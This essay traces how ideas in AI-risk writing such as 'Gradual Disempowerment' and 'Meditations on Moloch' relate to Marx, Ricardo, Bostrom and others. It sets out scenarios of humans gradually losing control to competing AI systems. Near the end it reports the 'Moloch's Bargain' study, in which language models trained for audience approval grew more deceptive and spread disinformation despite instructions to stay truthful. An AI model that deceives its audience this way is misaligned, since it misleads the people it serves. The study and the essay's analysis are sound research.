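"Gradual Disempowerment" does not cite Marx, but a general preference for recent work explains his absence well enough. The oldest of its about 70 references is a 1961 paper by the economist Nicholas Kaldor, and the list also omits Smith, Ricardo, Malthus and Weber. If the paper had cited Smith on markets and Weber on bureaucracy but not Marx on capital, that would be good evidence that something about Marx in particular had deterred its authors.

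Inheritance from economics doesn't fully explain why Marx is missing. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Giddens, Tilly and several political scientists, and they depart from economists' usual assumption by treating preferences as largely a product of culture. Marx is among the first authors students read in sociology and political science, yet they evidently used some of the literature from these fields without citing him. They may have taken only the particular findings they needed, as researchers from other fields often do, or they may have thought of Marx and decided against naming him. We can't tell which from the reference list.

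The habit of rarely citing Marx is probably more inherited from other fields than peculiar to AI safety. Comparing how often a few hundred papers cite Marx, Smith, Malthus and Weber would test this properly.

### The divide between AI safety and AI ethics

People who study AI and know Marx's work well are more likely to be in AI ethics, a neighbouring field concerned with fairness, accountability and the harms existing systems do. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky. They trace AI ethics partly to critical theory, which Magness and Makovi think is one of the main schools through which Marx has influence today.

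To find out how much the fields of AI safety and AI ethics work together, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for terms typical of either field. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms, and 609 matched both.

Roytburg and Miller then found that 83.1% of co-authorship collaborations stayed within one camp, significantly more than in networks where they had shuffled the labels or the links at random. Contact between the camps depended on few people. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one camp rose to 89.7%. 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields.

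These figures suggest that safety researchers are less likely to hear about Marx from a co-author. They don't show what safety researchers read, because Roytburg and Miller chose to study co-authorship rather than citations, and researchers can cite people they would never write with. The study also leaves out forums such as LessWrong and preprints that no conference had published.

The headline figure may also overstate the separation. Among authors with at least two papers in the data, 51% had matched terms from both fields. A single mention of fairness in an otherwise technical paper could be enough to count, so this doesn't show that they know much critical theory.

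Kulveit and colleagues write that work on gradual disempowerment will probably have to draw on sociology, political science, cultural studies and anthropology, among other disciplines. If more researchers from those disciplines join the field and the papers they co-write still don't cite Marx, inherited reading habits will be a much less convincing explanation for his absence.

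## Where structural AI risk took its ideas from

The arguments that led to "Gradual Disempowerment" go back about thirty years. Even if nobody copied Marx directly, these arguments could have come to resemble his in three ways. The first is independent invention. The second is common ancestry, where both sides draw on the same earlier writers. Marx studied Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus, David Ricardo and John Stuart Mill closely, and economists still teach much of what those four wrote. The third is transmission, where the idea comes from Marx through a later author who had absorbed his work, and this is the only case in which Marx would be a source for AI safety.

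### Colonists and uploaded minds

Futurists wrote the earliest of these arguments. In 1994 Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, wrote about "uploads", copies of human minds that run on computers. He argued that if employers can copy a good worker cheaply, the copies will multiply until wages fall to roughly the cost of running one. Hanson's "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998) applied similar reasoning to space. Colonists who devote nearly everything to sending out more colonists reach new resources first and come to dominate the frontier, whatever the project's founders wanted.

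The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this up in a 2002 paper that classified existential risks. Besides sudden disasters, he listed the slow erosion of human values by evolution, and he mentioned Hanson's colonists as a related case. He had already started a longer essay, which a mailing-list post by Michael Wilson (2004) quotes him as saying had been sitting half-written since 2001.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines uploaded minds that can rent mental abilities as separate modules. An upload that can hire a module for arithmetic has little reason to learn any. Others hire modules for language, and eventually for decisions about their own lives. Uploads that prefer to think for themselves are less efficient, and over time they lose out to those that outsource more. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In Bostrom's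 other scenario, the workers stay conscious but have given up humour, love and games for endless drudgery.

He also explains why competition hasn't already had this effect. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. The economy has done so for two centuries because people reproduce slowly and many want few children. Uploads could double their numbers in days, and without limits on copying, their incomes would fall close to subsistence.

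Parts of this essay reappear in later work on AI. Bostrom separates dying out from merely holding a shrinking fraction of the world's wealth, a distinction close to the one Kulveit and colleagues draw between absolute and relative disempowerment. He doubts that property rights would protect people who kept the older way of life, since their more productive competitors could influence governments to pass favourable laws. A single country could tax outsourcing, but it would fall behind countries that didn't. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control the process.

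Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, made a similar argument two years before Alexander's essay on Moloch. Sotala draws a comparison with Spiegelman's monster, a strand of viral RNA that evolved in a laboratory in the 1960s. Shorter strands copied themselves faster, so the RNA lost most of its length. Sotala expects that technology will tempt people to shed human traits in the same way, and that those who refuse will lose out to those who don't.

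All these arguments rely on natural selection, an idea that Darwin said Malthus's essay on population had helped him reach. In 1862 Marx wrote to Engels that Darwin had rediscovered English society among the animals and plants, with its competition and its Malthusian struggle for existence. Bostrom's account of selection therefore resembles Marx's account of competition partly because Darwin had borrowed from the economists Marx was criticising. Marx despised Malthus, however, and attributed low wages to the unemployment that capital creates, not to the number of births.

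### Competition between states

Allan Dafoe, who proposed the structural perspective with Zwetsloot in 2019, had started from the historical question of whether anyone controls technological change. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, that he began his doctorate at Cornell, in a department known for social constructivism. Constructivists study in detail how particular people design and choose technologies. His department dismissed technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society, as a straw man. Dafoe thought this left large patterns unexplained, such as the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

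He compares himself to someone who notices that the sea is highest when the moon is overhead. Scientists who study how wind and falling rocks make waves would be wrong to dismiss the pattern just because nobody can yet explain how the moon moves water, but the observer still needs to give them a mechanism.

Dafoe's 2015 article described a mechanism that drives the adoption of technology, called military–economic adaptationism. People can ignore a new technology until one group gains wealth or military strength by using it. Other groups then have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa regime. By his account, its rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. This lasted for roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and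 said he would return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could from Western industry.

Japan's refusal of guns is a single case, and Dafoe says most others are less clear-cut. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that Japan could hold out for so long only because it was an island. That fits the mechanism well, since Japan lost the freedom to refuse guns when foreign navies could easily reach its coast.

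Marx and Engels had described similar pressure in the *Communist Manifesto*, five years before Perry arrived. They called cheap goods the "heavy artillery" that batters down Chinese walls, and wrote that nations must adopt capitalist production "on pain of extinction". Dafoe gives more weight to military competition. He thinks it limited how people could live for most of history, long before capitalism, so his claim is broader than theirs.

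He then applied the mechanism to AI. In conference slides, Dafoe (2019) listed political challenges ranging from labour displacement to militarisation, and noted that competition, especially between great powers, makes many of them worse. A year later, he named the general problem "value erosion" in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. When people must trade something they value against competitive performance, intense competition pushes them to sacrifice it. He pointed to Bostrom's 2004 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) for this idea.

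A reader objected in the comments that competition often makes products safer, because customers will pay for safety. On this view, the danger comes from externalities, or harms to people outside the transaction. Dafoe answered that a race has a built-in externality, because whatever one side does to raise its chance of winning lowers the other's. Both sides therefore invest more in winning than is good for them jointly. He added that racers may accept more risk to themselves. They could state their whole disagreement in the terms of an economics course, which helps explain why neither needed Marx.

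Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, came close to the central claim of "Gradual Disempowerment" three years before that paper. He wrote that technology had been good for workers and liberal institutions over the last two centuries, but that this arguably depended on how much the new technology required them, and might not continue indefinitely.

### Ricardo's machine

Kulveit and colleagues take their economics of automation mainly from a 2018 paper by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to more complex ones. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but somebody still has to know what to calculate. AI could do both kinds of task, which Korinek and Stiglitz call "worker-replacing technological change". Kulveit and colleagues also present a simplified model, inspired by later work by Korinek and Suh, in which the share of tasks that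 only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. In the model, wages rise at first but collapse before machines can do everything, so rising pay would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

David Ricardo had raised the basic worry in 1821. He added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy* to withdraw his earlier opinion that machines benefit every class. In his example, a capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in the food and other necessities that support his workers. In an ordinary year they produce necessities worth £15,000. He consumes £2,000 of this, a 10% profit on his capital, and has £13,000 left to employ the same people again.

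One year he sets half of them to build a machine. They produce a machine worth £7,500, and the other half produce necessities worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before. He again consumes £2,000, which leaves him

£7,500 − £2,000 = £5,500

to employ people with the following year. That is about 58% less than before. His own income needn't fall at all, provided that the machine lets the remaining workers produce enough to maintain it. Ricardo concluded that workers who feared machinery were not simply mistaken. He still opposed discouraging it, because capital would move abroad, and he thought that owners usually paid for machines out of new savings, which would soften the effect.

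The example separates an owner's income from the number of people he employs. Kulveit and colleagues imagine the same separation across a whole economy. Marx praised Ricardo for seeing that machinery produces surplus workers as well as goods, and built on the point in *Capital*. Larry Liu's *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* (2025) applies both men's analyses of machinery under capitalism to AI, on the grounds that firms are introducing AI in a capitalist economy too. But an economist can get the idea that machines displace workers from Ricardo without turning to Marx.

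The coordination problem also appears outside Marx. Mill's *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), for decades the standard English textbook, supposes that factory workers would all be better off with a nine-hour day than with ten hours. Each would still gain by working ten hours while the others stopped at nine, so they might need a law to get what they all wanted. This has the same structure as Marx's account of the mill-owners, published nineteen years later, except that Mill's competitors are workers. Marx added the inspectors' evidence and the claim that capital's appetite has no limit.

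Even the cup of coffee in "Gradual Disempowerment" closely resembles an example in *Wealth of Nations* (1776), where Smith uses a labourer's woollen coat to show how many strangers help make one plain object. Common sources explain much of the economic argument, but less of the conclusion that people could lose control of the whole system, since Smith thought self-interest often served the public well and Mill expected laws to work.

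### From faulty machines to runaway companies

AI researchers mostly came to structural risk from trying to make a single system do what its designers intend. Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" (2019) was an important step. He argued that machine learning makes people better at achieving whatever they can measure, and that this may drift from what they want. Police could reduce reported crime without preventing crime, and companies could raise profits by manipulating customers. He also feared that training would produce "greedy" patterns of behaviour, which persist because they gain influence, and he compared this with competitive economies and ecosystems. Kulveit and colleagues cite him for the narrower point that AI labour may be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee.

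In a 2021 essay, the mathematician Andrew Critch located the problem in the market rather than the machine. In his "production web" scenario, companies gradually automate their management and increasingly trade with one another. A board that slows its own company down loses business to the others. Eventually the web uses up things people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water, even though each company's machines do their jobs competently. Critch wanted researchers to study processes that would continue much the same if any participant were replaced. Marx's capitalist, who acts as "capital personified", is also replaceable in this sense. Critch seems to have reached this idea through questions about how multiple AI systems interact. A year earlier he had written ARCHES with David Krueger, who later co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment".

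In May 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge answered an early version of an objection that critics later raised against "Gradual Disempowerment", that people who own capital would keep their power. He argued that landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the political system at the start of the Industrial Revolution, but became minor players or irrelevant over one or two centuries, in many countries without violence.

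Millidge gives several reasons why landowners lost ground to industrialists, and he expects them to apply again. New kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, earned more than land. Landowners couldn't buy a share of everything, because much of the growth came from new firms that needed little outside money. They also couldn't charge industrialists the full value of a site, because they didn't know what a factory there would earn. And owners who do invest have limited control over managers, who know the business better.

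His remaining reason is arithmetical. Suppose newcomers take a fraction *f* of the economy's wealth in each round of growth. After *n* rounds the original owners hold

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

of the total. If newcomers take 1% each time, the original owners still have half after 69 rounds. But Millidge thinks that incumbents today probably keep less than half of the new value. If they kept exactly half, and each round of growth were large enough to dwarf existing wealth, their share would be 12.5% after three rounds. They could still be much richer than before.

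The parallel is imperfect because the industrialists who displaced the aristocrats were people, so humanity as a whole lost nothing. AI systems could play the industrialists' role only if they could keep and reinvest what they earned. Millidge accepts this and proposes preventing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves independently. Voting reform, taxes on inherited estates and cheap imported grain also weakened Britain's landowners.

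Marx and Engels open the *Manifesto* with much the same history, in which industry outgrows feudal property and a new class displaces the landowners. Millidge also writes of people extracting the "surplus value" of an AI economy, but he uses the term in the ordinary economic sense of gains from production and trade, rather than in Marx's. None of his five reasons depends on Marx, and the fall of the aristocracy is commonly taught in schools.

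### Authors who had absorbed Marx

If Marx's ideas influenced structural AI risk research, they most likely did so through the social scientists whom Kulveit and colleagues cite. Anthony Giddens is a surprisingly direct link. Kulveit and colleagues cite his book *The Constitution of Society* (1984) for their first claim, that people's actions influence large social systems, which in turn shape people's future. In its introduction, Giddens describes the book as an extended reflection on Marx's remark that people make history, but not in circumstances of their own choosing.

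So one idea from Marx did reach "Gradual Disempowerment" through Giddens, but it is a very general one. The remark comes from *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852), Marx's study of a French coup, and is about how the past constrains political action, not about capital, competition or machines. Giddens also criticized Marx, so a reader could learn the general idea from him without learning to see capital as Marx did.

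Charles Tilly's debt to Marx was more open. In 1978 he described his own analysis of revolutions as "resolutely pro-Marxian", with some reliance on Weber and Mill. Yet *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the book that Kulveit and colleagues cite, departs from Marx in the argument they use. Tilly thought that theories that explain the state by how a society produces goods neglect war. In his account, rulers needed soldiers and taxes to fight other rulers, and had to bargain with their subjects to get them. Kulveit and colleagues use this argument about armies and taxes to explain why states extended political rights and paid for schools.

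Dafoe is connected to Marx through the question he set out to answer, that of technological determinism. In *Does Technology Drive History?*, the historian Merritt Roe Smith (1994) credits Marx with launching the modern debate on the subject. Marx wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. The economist Robert Heilbroner used that line as the epigraph and subject of a well-known 1967 article. Dafoe's 2015 article cites both Smith's book and Heilbroner's article, so he knew the debate had started with Marx.

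When he described the earlier theorists to 80,000 Hours, though, he named Langdon Winner, Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul, who wrote about technology as an independent power. Marx's ideas may also have reached structural AI risk through Ellul, at least, who had read *Capital* as a student and taught a course on Marx at Bordeaux for many years.

Scholars disagree about whether Marx was a determinist. By the 1970s most Marxists rejected that reading as crude, until the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended it in 1978. Levine and Wright, in *Rationality and Class Struggle* (1980), agreed that Marx was very likely a determinist but didn't think Cohen's version of determinism worked. Critics asked what makes societies adopt the arrangements that suit their technology. In 1990 the philosopher Christopher Bertram answered that societies compete, and that those with less productive arrangements lose to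 the others. Dafoe inherited the question from Marx, but probably not his mechanism, which is very similar to Bertram's. He may have known Bertram's article, but he describes starting from large historical patterns and looking for a cause, so it seems at least as likely that he arrived at the idea independently.

### Obliteration by incorporation

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for what happens when an idea becomes so widely known in a field that people use it without citing its author, and later without knowing who the author was. Few physicists cite Newton when they use his laws of motion. Merton also noticed a related pattern, in which readers credit an old idea to the recent author from whom they learned it. The citation of Giddens is a fairly good example of this second pattern.

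An exchange in Dafoe's interview with 80,000 Hours illustrates how the larger process might work. When Dafoe explained that competition forces societies to adopt useful technology, Wiblin called this very obvious and asked why the constructivists had missed it. He then corrected himself, saying it was obvious to him because he had "literally been taught this", in books and perhaps as an undergraduate, but he didn't say whose idea it was.

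Merton's concept of obliteration by incorporation best fits the claim that technology shapes society. Smith writes that Marx's position on this has become embedded in our culture. Someone who absorbed it there would have no particular reason to cite him. But the obliteration is incomplete, because historians of technology still name Marx when they discuss the question.

This explanation fits less well for the pressure of competition. That idea is common knowledge among economists, but Marx shared it with Mill and others, so leaving out his name doesn't erase its only source. The explanation fits badly for the idea of capital as a process that expands without limit and uses its owners as agents. Economists never accepted that idea, so they can't have absorbed it and forgotten its source. If AI researchers describe something similar, they either worked it out again or found it outside standard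 economics.

Economists absorbed the ideas of both Marx and Malthus, but Malthus's name stayed attached to his. Bostrom writes of a "Malthusian era" and Dafoe of a "Malthusian state", and both expect readers to know which mechanism they mean. "Marxist" could have become the usual word for a system that its own managers have to serve, but most people hear it as the name of a political position.

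## "Meditations on Moloch" and its relation to Marx

Rationalists use the name "Moloch" for a system that even its own managers have to serve. They took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" (1956), which addresses the cities, armies and banks of its time as Moloch, a god in the Hebrew Bible to whom parents sacrificed children. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander (2014) built a theory of competition around the name. This essay is probably where many rationalists first met an argument that sounds like Marx's, so it matters where Alexander got it. He also left unusually direct evidence of what he thought about Marx at the time.

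### Why a hated system lasts

Alexander starts from a question he finds in Ginsberg's poem: if everyone hates the current system, who keeps it going? Ginsberg answers "Moloch". Alexander doesn't take the demon literally, but he thinks picturing the system as an agent makes it easier to see that no agent is in charge.

"Meditations on Moloch" first describes a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it. The country needs no dictator, because each citizen does best by obeying as long as they expect the others to obey, even if everyone hates the shocks.

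Alexander admits that this is contrived, and lists fourteen more cases, which he calls multipolar traps. He thinks ten are clear, including bidders who end up paying $10 for a one-dollar bill, couples in which both partners have to work because other couples do, arms races, cancer, and governments that cut taxes to attract business from one another. The other four fit less exactly: education, scientific research, government corruption and the US Congress.

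He gives numbers for one of them. A thousand companies each run a fish farm on the same lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. The waste from one farm costs every farm $1 a month. A filter stops a farm's waste but costs $300 a month to run. If *k* farms run without filters, the monthly profits are

1,000 − *k* for a farm without a filter, and
700 − *k* for a farm with one.

Each farm earns $700 if all of them use filters and nothing if none do. But a farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. Once 400 farms switch off their filters, they earn $600 each, less than the $700 they would earn if all farms filtered, and the other 600 farms earn $300 each. A voluntary pact fails because each farmer still gains by breaking it. The choice between keeping and dropping human approval has the same structure,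 with two firms instead of a thousand.

The case closest to Marx is a sweatshop. The owner may want to pay his workers more, but then he would have to raise his prices, and cheaper rivals would bankrupt him. The rivals may be kind people who also want to pay more, but none of them can raise wages without a guarantee that the others won't undercut him. Alexander stresses that this is different from saying capitalists are greedy. J. Simpson, the London box maker in *Capital* who would have signed any petition for a law on hours, was in much the same position.

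Alexander's general rule for all these cases is that when people compete for one thing, somebody finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who give it up prosper, and the rest must copy them or disappear. Eventually everyone is back in the same relative position, without the thing they gave up. He illustrates this with rats that make art on an island where food becomes scarce. A sect that gives up art to search for food loses slightly fewer members in each generation, and eventually no rat makes art.

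### Technology and the Gardener

If the rule is right, people should already be living at bare subsistence. Alexander gives four reasons why they aren't. Resources may be plentiful for a while, so people can keep habits that don't help them compete. Some sacrifices are physically impossible or unprofitable. Firms also have to please their customers, which ties profit to what people want, but only loosely. In one of his examples, coffee growers start using a harmful pesticide that their customers don't know about and the government hasn't yet regulated. The fourth reason, and the only one he relies on, is coordination, through governments, guilds and even friendships.

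Scott Alexander expects technology to weaken three of the four limits on destructive competition, which are spare resources, physical limits and the need to serve human values. Technology uses up spare resources and overcomes physical limits, and automation lets economic activity grow without serving anyone's values. Technology could strengthen the fourth limit, coordination, but it also gives each side in a conflict more power. Alexander fears that human-level AI could lead to the futures of uploaded minds that Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom described.

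No country could escape alone, since less scrupulous rivals would overtake it, and Alexander thinks a dictatorship would have the same problem. He concludes that people need a "Gardener", a superintelligent AI that cares about human values and is too powerful for any competitor to displace. This AI would fill the role of Bostrom's singleton. Alexander calls it Elua, after a gentle god in Jacqueline Carey's fantasy novels.

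In a comment on Armstrong's *Moloch* (2014), a LessWrong post about Alexander's essay, James Miller wrote that human productivity depends on Elua. Moloch would therefore spare Elua until people had fully automated the economy, and might then act quickly. "Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, made nearly the same claim about the need for human workers more than ten years later. Miller seems to have reached it from Alexander's fable alone.

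### Moloch before Ginsberg

Marx compared capital to Moloch a century and a half before "Meditations on Moloch". In *Theories of Surplus Value*, he writes that capital at compound interest appears as a Moloch "demanding the whole world as a sacrifice". The journal *Historical Materialism* dates the passage to October or November 1862.

Marx was writing about lending. A lender sees only the two ends of the circuit M–C–M′, in which money returns as more money, and not the work that produced the gain. In *Capital Vol. III Part V*, £1,000 lent at 5% becomes £1,050 after a year. If the lender keeps reinvesting the interest, he has about £1,980 after 14 years and £131,500 after a century. The eighteenth-century writer Richard Price calculated that a penny lent at 5% when Christ was born would have grown into more gold than 150 million Earths could hold. Marx's Moloch is never satisfied because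 nobody could pay such a debt.

Marx's Moloch therefore stands for a claim on other people's work that grows without limit, whereas Alexander's stands for competition. Marx came closer to Alexander's sweatshop example in his 1864 address to the International Working Men's Association, where he compared child labour in British industry to the child sacrifices of Moloch's religion. He added that Moloch, unlike British industry, had not singled out the children of the poor.

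In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), a young man watches a great factory machine explode and, in his horror, sees it turn into Moloch, with workers marching into its mouth. Marx's *Capital* had similarly described an automated factory as a "mechanical monster" with "demonic power", though without using the name Moloch. *Demonology of the working class* quotes this passage. Lang and his screenwriter, Thea von Harbou, could have read both *Capital* and Marx's 1862 notebooks, which his editors had published by 1910.

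The dates make it possible that Marx influenced Lang, but they don't prove it. Lang could have found Moloch in many other places. In Gustave Flaubert's novel *Salammbô* (1862), the people of Carthage burn children for the god, and the Italian film *Cabiria* (1914) shows his temple with a giant mouth for an entrance. "Moloch" had also become an ordinary German word for anything that devours people. Proving that the image came from Marx would require evidence such as a letter or a note on the script.

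The link between Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* and Ginsberg is better documented. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025) reports that Ginsberg got the idea for Moloch from the film. Ginsberg said that a San Francisco hotel had looked like a monstrous face while he was on peyote, and later acknowledged that memories of the film lay behind the vision.

Ginsberg may not have needed Lang to connect Moloch with capital. "America", a poem in the same book as "Howl", mentions communist meetings he attended as a child and includes the line "You should have seen me reading Marx." A poem is weak evidence of what its author read, but this one makes it at least as plausible that Marx influenced Ginsberg directly as that he did so through Lang.

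Alexander took a name and a way of personifying civilisation from Ginsberg, who doesn't explain how competition works. Alexander also knew the political reading of the poem, and writes that capitalism is a big part of what Moloch represents but "doesn't quite fit".

### The route through Nick Land

Marx's ideas could also have reached the essay through the British philosopher Nick Land. In the 1990s Land drew heavily on *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari develop Marx's claim that capital keeps breaking through limits it sets for itself. Land dropped Marx's hope that workers would take control. He described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that builds itself out of human resources. By 2014 he was a leading writer in neoreaction, a far-right movement hostile to democracy.

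One version of Alexander's opening lists his reading for that month as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ginsberg's poem and Land's "On Gnon". Gnon, the initials of "Nature or Nature's God" in reverse, is a neoreactionary name for the laws of nature and society that punish anyone who ignores them. Land recommends obeying Gnon. Another neoreactionary Alexander discusses wants to capture Gnon and build a walled garden where civilised life can continue. Alexander answers that Moloch will kill them both anyway.

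Land thus influenced the later part of the essay, including its inhuman gods, and a chain of readers runs from Marx to Alexander. But little of Marx's argument seems to have reached Alexander this way. Gnon concerns the survival of societies in general, and Alexander brings Land in mainly to disagree with him. Alexander had also used the fish farm example in his earlier "Non-Libertarian FAQ", and calls the example the core of his objection to libertarianism. This suggests that the mechanism came from a debate about markets and regulation.

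### What Alexander thought of Marx

"Meditations on Moloch" mentions Marx in a bracketed aside after the sweatshop example. Alexander writes that, from his "very little knowledge of Marx", Marx understood this point very well, and that people who reduce him to a complaint about greedy capitalists do him a disservice. The aside may have been added after July 2014, since at least two versions of the essay's opening exist and Alexander may have revised other parts too.

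By September he was less generous. After reading the philosopher Peter Singer's *Marx: A Very Short Introduction*, a summary he chose because he finds old philosophical texts off-putting, he wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review: Singer on Marx* that Marx was even worse than he had thought. But one passage impressed him. In it, Singer imagines 50,000 suburban commuters who each take an hour to drive the ten miles to work. If they all took the bus, they would arrive in twenty minutes, but no one gains by switching alone. Singer says Marx saw this kind of irrationality in capitalism, where countless individual choices produce a society that nobody chose, not even the capitalists.

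Alexander says he had looked for this insight for about fifteen years, since he discovered libertarianism and felt that something was wrong with it. He had worked it out only in the previous year or so, and fully written it up in "Meditations on Moloch". He concedes that Marx "seems to have sort of had it". When he was younger, he read Marx's argument that capitalists would compete each other into the ground, but dismissed it because that hadn't happened.

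Alexander's own account is the best available evidence that he came up with the idea independently of Marx. It is believable partly because he had little to gain by admitting that a thinker he despised had got there first, or that he had once missed the point. But he had read the relevant passage and rejected it, and he may have remembered more of it than he realised, so "rediscovery" is probably a better word than "independent invention".

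He was partly right to dismiss the prediction. Marx wrote in *Capital* that one capitalist always kills many, and small firms have survived in much larger numbers than he expected. But Marx thought the winners would grow by absorbing the losers, so the existence of prosperous capitalists doesn't refute him.

Alexander also suspects that Marx stumbled on a useful example without grasping the general pattern. He notes that Singer invented the commuter example instead of quoting Marx. Marx's texts are evidence against this suspicion. Singer could have used the Staffordshire potteries' petition, which Marx cites to support a general claim about free competition.

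Marx had already described the mechanism in *Wage Labour and Capital*, lectures he gave in Brussels in December 1847. A capitalist buys better machines and undercuts his rivals, who then buy the same machines. The price falls, and he has to sell far more goods to stay where he was. Marx says this law gives capital no rest. The law is close to Alexander's rule, although here buyers gain from the cheaper goods. Marx never extended the idea to rats, cancer cells or arms races. Engels came nearest to a general version in a letter of 1890, where he wrote that each person's will obstructs everyone else's, and "what emerges is something that no one willed."

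Alexander is mostly right about who came first. Malthus published his essay on population in 1798, twenty years before Marx was born, and in 1833 the economist William Forster Lloyd explained why common land is overgrazed. Slate Star Codex also quotes at length Mill's example of the nine-hour day, including his remark that the more workers keep to nine hours, the more each can gain by working ten.

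Mill thought economists had paid too little attention to the point, and he stated the need for a binding law more clearly than Marx did in his Brussels lectures. But Alexander dates Mill's passage to twenty years before *Capital*, which makes Mill seem to have written well before Marx, when Marx actually gave those lectures a few months before Mill's book came out.

Alexander's most serious charge is that Marx took coordination for granted, assuming that workers would immediately act together for the common good once the capitalists had gone. Marx did not assume this about workers under capitalism. The *Communist Manifesto* says competition among workers keeps breaking up their organisations. In *Capital*'s chapter on the working day, Marx writes that workers must unite to force through a law that stops them from selling themselves and their families "into slavery and death" by voluntary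 contract.

Alexander also suggests that Marx saw capitalists as useless because he didn't realise that they coordinate production. But *Capital* says that any large group of people working together needs direction, as an orchestra needs a conductor. The third volume adds that the person who directs the work doesn't have to own the means of production, just as a conductor doesn't have to own the instruments.

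The charge is much stronger against Marx's account of life after capitalism. Marx imagines free people who share the means of production and plan their work together, and says their relations would be "perfectly simple and intelligible". He doesn't explain what would stop one workshop from doing less or keeping more than its share. In 1873 he mocked the idea of writing recipes "for the cook-shops of the future". Alexander blames this omission partly on a belief that human nature would change completely with the economy. Marx's view was less extreme, since a footnote in *Capital* distinguishes human nature in general from its form in each period. But that makes the omission harder to excuse, because some selfishness might survive the revolution. Alexander asks for a system that handles free riders and competition better than capitalism does, and Marx doesn't offer one.

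### Whether competition is that severe

Zvi Mowshowitz (2019), in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, objects to the assumption that people must make any sacrifice that makes them more competitive. They would have to if competition were so nearly perfect that the smallest disadvantage eventually ruined a firm, but competition is rarely like that. For example, kingdoms don't reliably expand until they collapse, and coffee isn't regularly found to contain poison. The objection also applies to Marx's mill-owners. Robert Gardner, for example, lost nothing by shortening the working day at his Preston mills.

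Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish people, and that making them 95% selfish would be enough to change the outcome. Alexander's fish farm example allows a rough test of this claim. If a farmer values a dollar lost by another farmer at 5% of his own, switching off his filter gains him $299 and costs the other 999 farmers $999 in total, which he counts as about $50, so he still switches it off. He would have to value their losses at about 30% of his own to leave it running. At 5%, he keeps the filter only if it costs less than about $51 a month, so slight generosity can solve the problem when filters are cheap, but not at the price in Alexander's example.

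Armstrong also argues that competition can stop short of an extreme. If a political party does best with 80% fluff and 20% substance, competition drives it to that mixture, and some substance survives. A commenter replied that whole societies are less likely to stop at such a mixture, because one that cares only about conquest can overrun the others. That is a fair reply for states at war, but it hardly applies to makers of garments or coffee.

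Some readers doubt that Moloch is a single problem. A commenter on Armstrong's post thought the essay mixed harms to outsiders with cases where buyers lack information. *Meditations on Mot*, a dialogue, suggests that one could just as well blame most suffering on Mot, the Canaanite god of death. The criticism holds for some of the examples. Calling both the coffee growers' pesticide and an arms race "Moloch" hides the fact that better information could solve the first but would do much less about the second.

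### How the name spread

The essay reached professional researchers within a week. Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote that colleagues there might study the idea under a "more respectable/boring" name. When another LessWrong user wondered why economists had no term for this kind of competition, others suggested "positional good" and Robert Frank's "positional arms race", but nobody in that exchange suggested Marx.

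By 2025 the name Moloch had appeared in the title of a machine-learning paper, "Moloch's Bargain", by Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University. They had language models compete for the approval of simulated audiences and trained them on the results. The models became more persuasive and less honest, even when they were instructed to stay truthful.

| Task | Gain with the audience | Change in what the models wrote |
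|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Election campaigns | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These are relative increases, so even the 188.6% could mean few posts if disinformation was rare to begin with. Simulated audiences may also reward different things from real ones. A Language Log post connected the title with LessWrong's page on Moloch and raised the question of how Ginsberg would feel about his poem's influence on Silicon Valley. The experiment fits Alexander's rule better than Marx's account of capital because it contains no owners, wages or accumulation, only models that gain approval by becoming less honest.

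## Political coding among rationalists and effective altruists

According to the political coding hypothesis, AI safety researchers rarely cite Marx because doing so would make some readers suspect that they are Marxists. For example, a writer can call an arms race "Moloch" instead of citing Marx for the same point, which gives readers no hint of her politics.

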